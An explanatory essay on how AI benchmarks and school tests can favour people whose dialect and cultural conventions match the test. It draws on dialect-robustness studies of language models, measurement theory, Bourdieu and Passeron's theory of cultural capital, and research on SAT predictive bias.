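# How AI benchmarks can favour users whose conventions match the test, and how evaluation reports can detect it

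## How can a test that treats everyone alike favour some of them?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Every model gets the same questions and is marked by the same rule. Schools examine pupils in much the same way, so that nobody gets an easier paper. This only guarantees an equal procedure, because every question is worded in a particular way and assumes some background knowledge. People who are used to that wording and have that background have less to do than people who don't, and the marks can reward this head start along with the ability being tested. The French sociologists Pierre Bourdieu and Jean-Claude Passeron built a theory of schooling around this possibility.

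A verb ending can be enough to put some test-takers at a disadvantage, as a small experiment shows. Terry, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *African American English speaking 2nd graders, verbal–s, and educational achievement*, played 60 recorded addition and subtraction word problems to 18 American second graders. All the children spoke African American English (AAE), a dialect with a consistent grammar of its own. According to several influential accounts, that grammar has no -s on verbs, so "Mary drink coffee" is correct and "Mary drinks coffee" is not. A third of the problems had the -s of standard classroom English, a third dropped it, and a third had plural subjects ("the cooks make"), which take no -s in either dialect. The arithmetic never went beyond single digits. The children answered 70.8% of the problems correctly when they contained the -s and 77.5% when they did not.

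Eighteen children is a very small sample, and the difference was statistically significant across children but narrowly missed significance across problems. No speakers of standard English took part, so the experiment measures one group's disadvantage but leaves the other group's advantage to inference. The children did about as well on the plural problems, which were correct in both dialects, as on the ones in AAE, so they needed only a test that avoided a single ending, rather than one in their own dialect.

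### The parts of a benchmark

One of those problems, slightly shortened, will do as a specimen. The third version is an invented addition.

- **Standard English:** A cook makes chili. He uses two green peppers and two red peppers. How many peppers does he use in all?
- **AAE:** A cook make chili. He use two green peppers and two red peppers. How many peppers do he use in all?
- **Indirect request:** A cook makes chili with two green peppers and two red ones. I was wondering if you could tell me how many peppers that is.

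The correct answer is 4 each time. Taken literally, the indirect version contains no question, and "yes, I could" would be a truthful reply, but hardly anyone would mean it literally.

Each version is an *item*, one question or task in a test. The *answer key* contains the answers or grading rules that the test counts as correct; AI researchers usually call it "ground truth". A benchmark combines many items with an answer key and a *metric*, which is a rule for turning the marked answers into a score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adds that a benchmark is typically a framework that a community of researchers has chosen to share, so that scores from different laboratories can be compared. A *leaderboard* is a table that ranks models by those scores.

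The *construct* is the ability or quality that the makers of a test want to measure, here the addition of small numbers. A *convention* is a habit of wording, layout or cultural reference that isn't part of the construct. A *convention effect* is a change in the score that occurs when only the convention changes.

A construct can't be observed directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts an AI capability with a person's height, which can be measured with a ruler. A capability has to be inferred from many items, each with some error, and the paper lists confusing phrasing as one source of error. Errors specific to single items tend to cancel out over a long test, because some raise the score and others lower it. The effect of a convention shared by every item doesn't cancel out. If all the items are in standard English, ease with standard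 English affects all of them in the same direction, and the resulting agreement between items looks just like evidence of a common ability.

Whether something counts as a mere convention depends on what the test is meant to measure. In its guidelines for fair tests, the American testing organisation ETS (2022) gives the example of an item that asks how many metres there are in 1.8 kilometres. If the item is meant to test multiplication, knowledge of the metric system is irrelevant, and needing it puts people who grew up with miles at a disadvantage. But that knowledge is exactly what the item should measure if it is meant to test metric conversion. ETS adds that if every group were equally familiar with the metric system, the multiplication item would be fair between groups but still a poor measure of multiplication.

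Somebody has to define the construct before anyone can say which features of an item are incidental to it. AI researchers often skip this step. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that more than half of the benchmarks in that review had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and that slightly under half had no reported argument or evidence that they measured it. If a benchmark of "reasoning" doesn't define reasoning, researchers have no principled way to decide whether following an indirect request is part of that ability or interferes with it.

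### Three meanings of "unfair"

People who call a test unfair may mean that one group scores lower on average, that the test measures the wrong thing for that group, or that somebody uses an accurate score in a way that harms the group. Any of these problems can occur without the others, and they need very different remedies.

A *group difference*, a gap in average scores, is the easiest to see and proves the least. Tape measures show that adults are taller than children, as ETS points out, but that does not make tape measures biased. Mathematics graduates outscore English graduates on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, because they know more mathematics. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019) defends college admissions tests on the same ground and likens their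 critics to people who blame a thermometer for global warming. That comparison assumes the tests measure accurately, which is the point in dispute. The profession's rulebook, which the council quotes, is more careful. It states that a gap does not in itself show bias but should prompt a closer search for it.

Measuring the wrong thing for one group is a fault in the instrument. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999), a chapter in a report on high-stakes school testing, gives the case of a verbal reasoning test full of expressions from one region or culture. People from that region get extra marks for where they come from, and equal scores no longer mean equal reasoning. Statisticians have an exact version of the requirement, which they call measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific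 Tests instead*, state it as follows:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X stands for the scores on the items, ξ (the Greek letter xi) for the underlying ability, y for some level of that ability, g for membership of a group, and F for the distribution of scores. The condition is that among people of equal ability, knowing someone's group should not help you predict their score. A test can meet this condition even when two groups differ widely in ability, and so in average score. An arithmetic test violates it if the -s on verbs makes AAE speakers score lower than equally able speakers of standard English. Test developers check each item for violations, which they call *differential item functioning* (DIF), meaning that an item is harder for one group than for another of equal measured ability.

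A test can also pass every such check and still do harm in use. Suppose two classes sit the same exam, but only one has been taught the material. The untaught class scores low, and the scores are accurate because those pupils don't know the material. The National Research Council considers it unfair to withhold their diplomas anyway. It holds test makers responsible for faulty measurement, and those who act on accurate scores responsible for the consequences. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025), in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, go further. They imagine a reading test that selects 80 to 90% of the students of colour in a large population for remedial teaching, but only 10% of the white students, and they advise against using it, whatever its technical quality.

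Rodriguez and Thurlow's advice concerns whether a school should sort children by a score, while the thermometer defence concerns what the score means. The two positions are in tension, and the advice may look like a return to judging tests by group differences, but somebody could accept the reading scores as accurate and still refuse to sort children by them.

### Who sits the test, and who lives with the result

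In a school examination, the pupil who answers the questions is also the one who passes or fails. If she fails because of how the questions were worded, she loses the place or the certificate.

A benchmark tests a model. Sühr and colleagues note that this reverses the usual set-up in research on algorithmic fairness, where a model measures people, for example by scoring loan applicants. No users are present or scored when a model takes a benchmark. Users are affected later, after developers, companies and regulators rely on the scores when deciding which models to improve, buy or allow.

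As an invented example, suppose model A answers 90 of 100 items correctly in standard English but only 70 of the same items in AAE, while model B answers 86 and 84. A leaderboard that uses only the standard English versions ranks A first. It treats both models alike, and its ranking is correct for the items it contains. But a user who writes in AAE would be better off with B, and she couldn't learn this from the leaderboard.

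Measurement specialists distinguish two ways for a test to miss its construct, both described by the National Research Council. The test may contain something irrelevant that gets in the way, or it may leave out something that matters. The arithmetic test had the first fault, because the -s was an irrelevant obstacle for the second graders, whereas the standard-English benchmark for models leaves out the range of ways in which people actually put their questions. Whether that counts as a defect depends on what people claim for the score. The leaderboard is a sound ranking of models on these items in this wording, but not a sound measure of how well each model answers arithmetic questions from the public.

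Group differences need the same care when the groups are types of input. A model that correctly answers fewer questions about Kenyan law than about American law may know less Kenyan law, in which case the benchmark has accurately measured a difference in knowledge. Only the wording changes in the pepper item, so harder arithmetic couldn't explain a reliable drop in the score.

### Where a convention gets in

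There are three places to look: the wording and layout of the input, the knowledge it assumes, and the answer that counts as correct.

Wording includes dialect, directness, spelling and regional vocabulary. ETS tells its writers to prefer "sandwich" to "hoagie", "hero" or "grinder", and warns that differences between British and American English can confuse people even when a test is in only one language. Layout includes the form of a question and the order of the answer options. For AI models, the clearest evidence comes from rewriting existing items. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Lin, Mao and colleagues hired AAE speakers to rewrite more than 1,200 benchmark items in their own dialect while preserving the correct answers. In one programming item, the writer opens by getting the listener's attention, talks through what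 the function should do, and comments on the examples along the way. Grammar is only part of what changes when people ask for things in their own way, and a program that only swaps verb forms will miss the rest. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that models lose accuracy on average when multiple-choice questions are written in non-standard dialects.

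Assumed knowledge is harder to spot, since the people who write the items usually have it. A question that requires knowing about the Fourth of July still favours Americans after a perfect translation, and a mathematics problem may require knowing how many players are in a soccer team. An item's setting can also favour a group. Rodriguez and Thurlow suggest setting science, mathematics and history items in wild rice cultivation, a centuries-old practice in American Indian communities in Minnesota. An AI benchmark can be slanted as a whole even if each question is reasonable. Branford and Kraft cite an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had a disproportionate number of questions about men and about Western places. The total score on such a dataset is misleading when presented as a measure of knowledge about the world.

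The remaining place where a test can favour some users is the answer key, which people tend to forget because it looks objective. Even for the pepper item, somebody has to decide whether "four" is as good as "4", and whether a correct number in the middle of a friendly sentence counts. Some of the mathematics items that Lin and colleagues used instruct the model to put its final answer between a pair of tags. A marking program that checked only between the tags would fail a model that did the sum correctly but ignored them. Better marking can fix this for arithmetic. It is much less clear how to fix a key for politeness, harm or good advice, where the judgement of what is correct may itself be one group's convention. Branford and Kraft give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used benchmark of hateful and toxic language. It relies on an automated tool called Perspective to decide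 what counts as toxic, so any bias in the tool affects the scores.

Rewording the questions will not expose a fault in the answer key. The three versions of the pepper item, for example, share one key. If a key accepted only the answer one group would give, a model could score the same on every version and still serve everyone else badly.

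## How do schools turn inherited culture into apparent merit?

Bourdieu and Passeron argued that French teachers in the 1960s took richness and style of expression into account at every stage of schooling, often without noticing, and to some degree even in the sciences. They added that children who had grown up with that style met a requirement nobody had explained to the others. *The Inheritors* (1964) made this argument in a study of French university students, and *Reproduction* (1970) expanded it into a general theory of schooling.

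They wanted to explain why access to university was so unequal. In *Bildung*, a German collection that opens with a 1966 essay, Bourdieu (2018) reports that a senior manager's child was eighty times as likely to reach university as a farm labourer's child, and forty times as likely as a worker's child. At the École Polytechnique, one of France's most prestigious colleges, 57% of the students were children of senior managers and professionals.

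Bourdieu relies on a survey of pupils around Paris by the researcher Paul Clerc. It found that family income had no effect of its own on school success once parents' qualifications were taken into account. Whether the father had passed the baccalauréat, the examination at the end of secondary school, mattered much more. When both parents had passed it, 77% of the children did well in their first year of secondary school, compared with 67% when only one had.

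These figures suggest that educated parents pass something on to their children, but they can't show that it is culture, because parents also pass on genes. Bourdieu expected that a full list of background variables, including grandparents' education and place of residence, would explain nearly all the differences without any appeal to innate ability. He was only proposing this analysis, and even if someone had carried it out, it would not have separated cultural inheritance from genetic inheritance.

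### From the home to the verdict

Children pick up much of what helps them at school without being taught it. Bourdieu lists knowledge of how the education system works, ease with language, and the general culture that comes from going to plays, museums and concerts with the family. Knowledge of the system varied widely between families. Among those whose children attended the shorter, less prestigious secondary schools, 15% could not name the nearest lycée, the academic secondary school that led to university. The figure was 36% among families whose children had stayed in the final classes of elementary school. Deliberate help seems to have counted for less. Parents of higher standing supervised homework more often, but Clerc found no direct link between how often parents helped and how well the child did.

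Bourdieu and Passeron called this inheritance *cultural capital*, meaning knowledge, speech and manners that people acquire largely at home and that an institution rewards. They used *habitus* for the lasting dispositions that come from upbringing, such as a way of speaking or a sense of which ambitions are reasonable. *A Study of Pierre Bourdieu's Theory of Inequality* (Ershadi, 2025) quotes their definition of habitus as training durable enough to keep shaping what people do after the teaching stops. Because a child's habitus forms first, it also affects how much the child can learn from later lessons.

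Grammar lessons show how schools turn inherited culture into apparent merit. Bourdieu and Passeron (1979) point out in *La reproducción*, the Spanish edition of *Reproduction*, that children already conjugate verbs and build sentences, and that the lessons supply names and rules that let them do so more deliberately. These rules describe the way children from educated homes already speak, while other children have to learn the speech and its description together, like the African American second graders who did worse on arithmetic problems when the verbs ended in -s.

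Teachers could close that gap by teaching the missing background. Bourdieu and Passeron argue that they have least reason to do so when the favoured pupils already know it, because those pupils do well without being taught it. Even in technical schools, where working-class children may start ahead because they learned to handle tools at home, they lose that advantage when the teacher explains the principles in scholarly language and treats their skill as mere tinkering.

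Examinations turn the advantage of inherited culture into marks. Sullivan (2007), in *Cultural Capital, Cultural Knowledge and Ability*, describes part of this advantage as knowing the "rules of the game", meaning what examiners reward. She reports Bourdieu's view that vague criteria do the most harm to students from outside the educated classes. If an examiner wants an essay to be "elegant" but never says what elegance involves, candidates need to have learned it somewhere else.

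Teachers, parents and pupils then take the marks for a measure of talent. This is *misrecognition*, mistaking an advantage that comes from background for individual merit. Bourdieu plausibly explains why it happens so easily. People who picked up their vocabulary at home don't remember studying it, so it feels to them like a natural gift. Bourdieu and Passeron also cite an experiment by the American psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who gave researchers rodents of the same origin but told some that theirs had been bred for intelligence and others that theirs had been bred for stupidity. The supposedly clever animals made significantly more progress. Bourdieu and Passeron suspected that sorting pupils into prestigious and lesser schools affects teachers and pupils in the same way, although an experiment on rodents is weak evidence for that.

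Many children never reach the examination. A worker's child had about a 2% chance of going to university, and Bourdieu thought that families learned these odds by seeing what happened to their neighbours' children. When parents said of the lycée that "it's not for us", they didn't only mean that they couldn't afford it. Bourdieu and Passeron call this withdrawal self-elimination. These children don't appear among the examination's failures, much as people who give up on an AI system don't appear in its complaint records.

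*Symbolic violence* is the imposition of one group's culture as simply the correct one, in a way that hides the power behind it. It needs no force, because the people who lose by the standard accept it. Verso Books' *Reading Notes on Pierre Bourdieu and Jean-Claude Passeron, The Inheritors* explain that the school also has *relative autonomy*, meaning that outside forces, including class, act on education only after the school has translated them into its own terms. Examiners don't have to be told to favour managers' children. They follow the rules of their profession and mark every script alike, yet class differences still become differences in marks. People believe the results because the examiners really are independent.

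### Why the survivors can score alike

One of Bourdieu and Passeron's own findings seemed to count against their theory. With their colleague Monique de Saint Martin, they tested arts students on understanding and using academic language. The usual link between social origin and results did not appear, and in places it even seemed to be reversed. If language was the main obstacle for working-class children, the working-class students should have done worst.

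The second half of *Reproduction* opens with their explanation that the students had come through years of selection, which had been stricter for some than for others. The English translation calls this *unequal selectedness*. Whenever pupils had to choose between educational paths, working-class children needed better results than others before their parents and teachers would consider the more ambitious one. Bourdieu points out that exceptional results were therefore required of the children least likely to achieve them. A manager's child with poor marks, by contrast, could go to a private school.

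To see how such a filter affects averages, suppose that eleven-year-olds from professional families average 110 on a language test, that those from working-class families average 100, and that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15.

| Who goes on to university | Share of professional group | Their average | Share of working-class group | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
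| Everyone | 100% | 110 | 100% | 100 |
| Anyone above 115 | 37% | 125.3 | 16% | 122.9 |
| Professional above 115, working-class above 120 | 37% | 125.3 | 9% | 127.0 |

Using the same pass mark for everyone shrinks the gap from 10 points to 2.4. Raising it by five points for the working-class children reverses the gap. Anyone who tested only the university students in the last row would conclude that a working-class background slightly helped with language. They would miss the children who would have shown the opposite, because those children were already at work.

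The real survivors appear to have been unusual. If working-class students had come from typical working-class families, students who were managers' children should have had about forty times as many university-educated relatives as the working-class students had. Among medical students, they had only four times as many. Results on the language exercises also depended directly on the type of secondary school a student had attended and on whether she knew Latin and Greek. Class had strongly influenced who took Latin, so the students' school records already reflected part of its effect. A researcher who compared only students with the same record would have unintentionally removed that part.

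The evidence is weaker for secondary schools. INED, France's national institute for demographic research, followed more than 17,000 pupils who were finishing primary school in 1962. Two of its researchers, Alain Girard and Henri Bastide, reported that about two thirds of the least favoured pupils who entered secondary school reached its fifth year without repeating a class, against little more than half of the most favoured. This is what we would expect if the least favoured pupils had been selected more strictly. But Broccolichi and Sinthon (2011), in *Comment s'articulent les inégalités d'acquisition scolaire et d'orientation ?*, checked the original figures and found that Girard and Bastide had divided the number of all pupils who reached the fifth year by the number who had started in a lycée. This inflated the rate for working-class pupils, most of whom had started in schools that offered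 shorter courses. The corrected figures are 27% for workers' children and just over 40% for the most favoured groups.

Broccolichi and Sinthon do accept that selection was stricter for working-class children. Those with middling marks went on to the better schools less often than others with the same marks. But the prediction that those who did go on would then do as well as everyone else was wrong. The table above rests on the same assumption as that prediction, that a child's position at eleven is fixed. In the French data, the gap between social classes kept widening during secondary school, so pupils who had entered level with their classmates could still fall behind.

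The theory risks being untestable because it can explain any result. Lower scores among working-class students can be attributed to class, equal scores to selection hiding the effect of class, and higher scores to even stricter selection. Researchers can test the theory only if they measure selection separately, by following a whole age group from the start, as INED did. The one time researchers thought they had confirmed the explanation in secondary schools, they had used the wrong denominator.

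### Is the school's language a better one?

The argument so far assumes that academic language is a convention that some children learn at home, but teachers have often believed otherwise. Zevenbergen (1998) notes that discussions of language and mathematics lessons mostly use a "deficit" model, which treats the pupil's home language as inadequate. If that model were correct, low marks would accurately reflect a handicap.

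In *The Logic of Nonstandard English* (1969), the American linguist William Labov attacked the idea that nonstandard English is illogical. One of his speakers, a fifteen-year-old from Harlem named Larry, argues in African American English that people all have different ideas of God, so nobody knows whether God exists, and that without God there is no heaven to go to. Labov rewrote the speech as a series of propositions to show that each step was there. He compared it with the speech of a college-educated man who spoke careful standard English but hedged, repeated himself and said little. The features that teachers heard as illogical follow rules. For example, "Don't nobody know" marks the negative twice, as standard Spanish does, without the two cancelling out.

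Labov also showed how a test can make a child seem to lack verbal skills he has. An eight-year-old named Leon gave an adult interviewer little more than single words, although the interviewer was a Black man who had grown up in Harlem. The interviewer then returned with potato chips and Leon's best friend, sat on the floor and brought up taboo words. This time Leon had so much to say that the two boys competed for the chance to speak. A psychologist who had seen only the first interview would have recorded that Leon had hardly any language.

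Some of the people Labov was criticising drew on the British sociologist Basil Bernstein, who, in Sullivan's summary, distinguished two codes. The *restricted code*, available to every class, has a small vocabulary and little variety of sentence structure. The *elaborated code* belongs to the educated classes and makes it easier to express abstract and analytical ideas. In Bernstein's best-known illustration, two children describe the same series of pictures. One says that three boys are playing football and that one of them kicks the ball through a window. The other says that they're playing and he kicks it and it goes through there, which is clear to anybody who can see the pictures.

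Labov thought Bernstein's work treated middle-class speech as superior in every respect. Bernstein replied that a code was not a dialect and that he had never said working-class children lacked language. He meant that they had learned to leave unsaid what the listener already knew, while the school expected them to spell it out. On this reading, he is fairly close to Bourdieu and Passeron, and Collins (2009) groups all three among the early theorists who argued that language and culture help reproduce inequality.

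Labov's evidence shows that nonstandard English has the resources for a logical argument, so a teacher who marks down the dialect as muddled thinking is mistaken. It doesn't show how often children from different classes will explain themselves fully to a stranger who already seems to know the answer, although Leon's two interviews are a good reason to distrust any estimate based on one kind of conversation. It also counts against Bourdieu's statement in the 1966 essay that the ability to handle complex logical structures seemed to depend on the language first spoken at home. That statement is about what children can do, and goes well beyond saying that schools reward a certain way of talking.

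### Refined taste, or the power to set the standard

To test the theory, researchers had to decide what to count as cultural capital, and many counted museum visits. Lareau and Weininger (2003), in *Cultural capital in educational research*, trace this practice to a 1982 American study by the sociologist Paul DiMaggio. DiMaggio asked students about their interest in art, music and literature, their knowledge of famous composers, and whether they considered themselves cultured. He then checked whether their answers predicted their school grades after controlling for ability, which he measured with a vocabulary test.

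Lareau and Weininger reject both halves of this procedure. They find that Bourdieu's writings don't tie cultural capital to the fine arts or treat it as separate from skill. Controlling for vocabulary test scores is the clearest problem, because Bourdieu considered language one of the two most effective parts of what families pass on. A study that holds vocabulary constant therefore removes much of the effect it is meant to measure.

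Lareau and Weininger's reading of cultural capital emphasises a social class's capacity to impose standards of evaluation that favour it. Knowledge of opera is cultural capital only where someone with authority rewards it. The same is true of a firm handshake, or a parent's knowledge of how to question a teacher's decision. Lareau and Weininger therefore want researchers to observe what happens when families deal with schools. They illustrate the method with two African American families, one middle-class and one living below the poverty line. Only the middle-class family had the knowledge that the school's standards rewarded. The example illustrates the process but, with only two families, can't show how common it is.

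Their definition shifts attention from pupils to the people who mark them. A researcher using it has to find out what examiners reward and who had a say in that, which she can't learn from a list of a family's cultural outings.

If cultural capital is whatever a school rewards, then the claim that it leads to success at school is nearly circular. Sullivan presses this objection and answers it by naming particular kinds of knowledge and measuring each separately from marks. In her research published in 2001, pupils who read more, and those who watched more demanding television programmes, had better examination results than others whose parents had the same class and education. Going to galleries, theatres and concerts, playing an instrument, and listening to classical music made no such difference.

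This counts against the version of the theory in which teachers reward signs of refinement, such as visiting museums or playing the violin. Sullivan suggests that books and television supply words and information that pupils can use in an examination, whereas paintings and music mostly don't. The pattern fits Bourdieu's emphasis on language rather well, but it fits equally well with the view that reading makes people better at history and that history marks ought to reflect it.

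Sullivan points out that schools may reward knowledge from home even if the curriculum is neither arbitrary nor rigged, and that there has been little evidence either way. Bourdieu and Passeron treat every school culture as arbitrary, meaning that its authority comes entirely from the groups behind it and not from its content. Showing that home background predicts marks can't establish this. One would have to show that a particular requirement is unrelated to the examination's purpose, which is roughly what researchers attempted with the SAT, the American college admissions test.

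### How much room the theory leaves for change

Many readers thought *Reproduction* left no hope of change, and Reay (2022) collects their complaints in *The more things change the more they stay the same*. The American educationist Henry Giroux saw no faith in the book that subordinate groups could change the conditions they lived in. Paul Willis, who had studied English working-class boys who defied their teachers, objected that it left out struggle altogether. Marina Subirats made the most careful criticism in her preface to the Spanish edition. She argued that if every possible school imposes an arbitrary culture, exposing what the French school does is pointless, because any replacement would do the same.

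Reay replies that people do choose, but from very unequal options, and that working-class families are often left with what others didn't want. She also uses Willis's own research against him. The boys he studied resisted everything the school stood for, and the outcome was still the traditional class hierarchy. This is a fair answer to the claim that the theory denies resistance, but Reay's examples don't answer Subirats's objection, which is a different one.

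The British sociologist John Goldthorpe objected, more damagingly, that the facts contradicted the theory. He relied on a 1980 study which found that many people in England and Wales had gone further in education than their parents. Reay answers that newer research shows social mobility declining in Britain and the United States, and that only about 10% of people from working-class backgrounds in Britain reach the higher professional and managerial jobs. But mobility figures can neither refute the theory nor confirm it. High mobility would show that social reproduction is incomplete, and low mobility would show that something is holding people in place, but that could be house prices or school fees as easily as cultural capital.

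Bourdieu's theory of exclusion also covers the growing number of working-class students who go to university. In his later work he called them "excluded insiders", students whom the system admits but is badly equipped to receive. Reay applies the phrase to the roughly 30% of working-class young people in England who enter higher education. They are concentrated in low-status universities, and they often end up with lower grades and salaries than their better-off contemporaries. If she is right, much of the sorting that used to happen at admission now happens within higher education.

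Part of the debate is about how widely the theory was meant to apply. Subirats thought the French reverence for high culture was exceptional even among capitalist countries, and noted that Spanish readers might find parts of the book hard to recognise. According to *Pierre Bourdieu's Sociology of Education*, his early writings dealt only with the peculiarities of the French system, and a model meant for other countries, with less weight on self-selection, came later. The first half of *Reproduction*, however, consists of numbered propositions about teaching in general, which partly excuses critics who took it for a universal law. Bourdieu blamed the title. Broady (2008), in *Förord till den svenska översättningen*, reports that it was among the things he regretted most, since people read only the titles of books. Passeron also addressed the misreadings and stereotypes of both books in a retrospective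 published in Spanish as *¿Qué queda hoy de Los herederos y La reproducción (1964-1971)?* (Passeron, 2022).

In *The Inheritors*, Bourdieu and Passeron proposed a "rational pedagogy", in which teachers would assume nothing and teach every pupil whatever the examinations demanded. They dismissed the idea of giving working-class culture the same standing in school as the official culture, calling it a "populist illusion". By 1970 they still thought rational pedagogy might remove the barrier, but they called it utopian because the groups that gained from the existing arrangement controlled the schools. Reay objects that the original proposal accepts the dominant culture as what working-class children ought to acquire.

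Schools can teach everyone the convention or stop giving marks for it. The better choice depends on whether the convention is part of the subject. An arithmetic test doesn't need the -s on verbs, but it is much harder to imagine a French literature exam that gives no credit for good French prose.

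## Are school tests biased, or do they record inequality made elsewhere?

In 2009, white students averaged 528 on the reading part of the SAT admissions test, and Black students 429. The College Board, which owns the test, attributes such gaps to unfairness in American society, not in the SAT, according to the news site Inside Higher Ed. Black students are less likely to have attended well-funded schools, and on this view the test only records the consequences. Bourdieu and Passeron's theory suggests that a test can also widen the gap, by rewarding habits that some students bring from home.

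Both explanations could be partly right. Average scores can't distinguish between them, so researchers compare scores with later outcomes, usually college grades, or compare the test's items with one another. The SAT does fairly well on both checks, but a test could pass both and still be biased in the way Bourdieu and Passeron had in mind.

### Does the same score forecast the same grades?

Suppose that students who score 1300 on the SAT go on to average 3.4 in their first year at college, on a scale that runs up to 4.0. If students from poor families who also scored 1300 regularly average 3.6, their scores understated what they could do. *Predictive bias* means that the same score forecasts different later performance for different groups. The standard check follows a definition that the psychologist Anne Cleary proposed in 1968. Researchers fit a single line to all the students,

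predicted grade = a + b × score

and then average the difference between actual and predicted grades within each group. If the average is positive, the scores *underpredict* that group's grades, as we would expect from a test biased against it. If it is negative, the scores *overpredict* them.

Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this check in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*. They used admissions files and transcripts from several of the twelve "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the eight Ivy League colleges, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford), which are among the most selective in the United States. The records covered 14,620 students who started between 2017 and 2023, excluding 2020. The researchers converted scores on the ACT, a rival test, to the SAT's scale of 400 to 1600, then compared the first-year grades of students who had the same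 score and were alike in school grades and many other respects, such as whether a parent had attended the college. They repeated the comparison for four kinds of disadvantage.

| Group | First-year grades compared with other students, at a score of 1400 |
|---|---|
| From less advantaged high schools | −0.03 (not statistically significant) |
| From low-income families | −0.04 |
| First in the family to attend college | −0.07 |
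| From underrepresented racial and ethnic groups | −0.11 |

None of the groups earned higher grades than its scores predicted. Friedman and colleagues describe the racial and ethnic gap as not large, but in their data an extra 100 points on the SAT corresponded to only about a tenth of a grade point. Students from these groups therefore earned roughly the same grades as other students who had scored 100 points lower. If the test were biased against them, they should have earned higher grades than other students with the same scores.

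School grades were a much weaker guide to college performance than test scores. Students with a perfect 4.0 high school GPA earned college grades less than 0.1 points higher than similar students with a 3.2. According to Friedman and colleagues, Brown, Caltech, Dartmouth, Harvard, Stanford and Yale all cited this research when they began requiring test scores again.

These are unusual colleges, and other places give different results. Friedman and colleagues cite a study of Chicago public school students in which high school grades predicted college graduation far better than ACT scores did. Studies agree more on the direction of the error for Black and Hispanic students. *The Revised SAT Score and Its Potential Benefits* (Santelices and Wilson, 2015) predicted first-year grades at the University of California from test scores, school grades and family background. The predictions were too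 high by 0.098 points for African American students and by 0.025 for Hispanic students. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper mostly found the same, and one found that school grades used alone overpredicted even more. Those studies also found that scores and school grades both underpredict women's performance, so by Cleary's definition the SAT is biased against women, although most of the public argument has been about race and class.

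Researchers still disagree about why overprediction happens. Differences between students' schools seem to explain some of it. Santelices and Wilson cite work in which accounting for schools' finances and teaching resources cut the error from 0.13 to 0.03 for African American students and from 0.15 to 0.08 for Hispanic students. Stereotype threat, the theory that anxiety about confirming a stereotype lowers test scores, doesn't explain overprediction well. If the anxiety affected only the test, these students should do better at college than their scores predict, not worse.

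Ordinary measurement error may also make scores overpredict the grades of a lower-scoring group. As an invented example, suppose that luck accounts for a tenth of the variation in scores within each group, and that one group averages 1100 and the other 1000. A score of 1200 is further above the second group's average, so more of the difference is likely to be good luck. For students who score 1200, the best estimate of their real level is 1190 in the first group and 1180 in the second. The scores would therefore slightly overpredict the second group's grades even if the test were perfectly fair. But if bias in the test lowered every score in the second group by ten points, the two errors would cancel out, and the scores would predict both groups' grades equally well. A finding of no predictive bias is therefore weaker evidence of fairness than it seems.

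The data also cover only students who enrolled, because only they have college grades. Someone who gets into Stanford with a low score probably had another strength that the admissions office noticed, and that strength may help her at college too. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that their check for bias still works if these other strengths are related to scores in the same way in every group. Unequal selectedness, the stricter filtering of disadvantaged students, is a reason to doubt that condition, and there is direct evidence that Ivy-Plus colleges treated applicants with the same scores differently.

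### Which admission criteria favour the rich?

Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, linked admissions records and test scores to the income tax returns of students and their parents. At the same SAT or ACT score, applicants from the richest 1% of families (incomes above $611,000) were 58% more likely to get into an Ivy-Plus college than middle-class applicants, whose parents earned between $91,000 and $114,000. The rich applicants had no such advantage at highly selective public universities such as Berkeley and Michigan.

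The colleges' preference for the children of their own graduates accounted for 46% of the advantage, and recruiting athletes accounted for another 24%. The remaining 31% was due to higher ratings for non-academic qualities such as leadership and extracurricular activities (the shares total 101% because of rounding). Much of the difference in ratings came from the applicants' high schools. Applicants from non-religious private schools were twice as likely to get in as those from public schools in affluent neighbourhoods, even with the same test scores and parental income. Admissions officers rated the private school applicants higher on everything except academic work.

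Chetty and colleagues then checked whether these preferences favoured people who later did well. They measured success by whether people reached the top 1% of earners, attended an elite graduate school or worked for a prestigious firm, and adjusted for the benefit of having attended a better college. Athletes, children of alumni and applicants with high non-academic ratings did no better than comparable applicants, and sometimes did worse. Test scores and academic ratings, however, were strongly related to later success.

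This finding weakens the case for dropping the test to help poorer applicants. An admissions office without test scores may well give more weight to leadership ratings, the kind of vague criterion that Bourdieu thought did the most harm to outsiders. But the study doesn't show that the test is fair. It compares applicants with the same scores, so it doesn't measure any unfair help that rich students had in getting those scores. Chetty and colleagues say that scores may partly reflect paid preparation, in which case they have understated the advantage of the rich.

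The study eases one worry about the Ivy-Plus grades. Friedman and colleagues accounted for athletes and graduates' children but not for the non-academic ratings. Those ratings were weak predictors of later success, so leaving them out probably didn't distort the comparison much.

The more serious difficulty is that examiners also assign college grades. Friedman and colleagues reason that students whom a test underrates will outperform others with the same score in college, provided that the college judges them without the same bias. If professors mark a student down for the same unfamiliar phrasing that lost her points on the SAT, her low score will correctly predict her low grades. Bourdieu and Passeron claimed that French teachers rewarded style at every stage of schooling, so their theory, like the College Board's, implies that test scores will predict grades accurately.

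The Ivy-Plus results count against a narrower and common complaint, that rich students use coaching to buy points that don't reflect anything they can do. If that were true, those students should earn lower grades in college than less coached classmates with the same scores. Friedman and colleagues found no sign of this. Shared conventions could still explain the score gap, but only if professors reward them about as much as the SAT does. For shared conventions to explain the later careers as well, graduate schools and employers would have to reward them too. Bourdieu would have found that plausible, but nobody has shown it with these data.

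### How do test developers check a single item?

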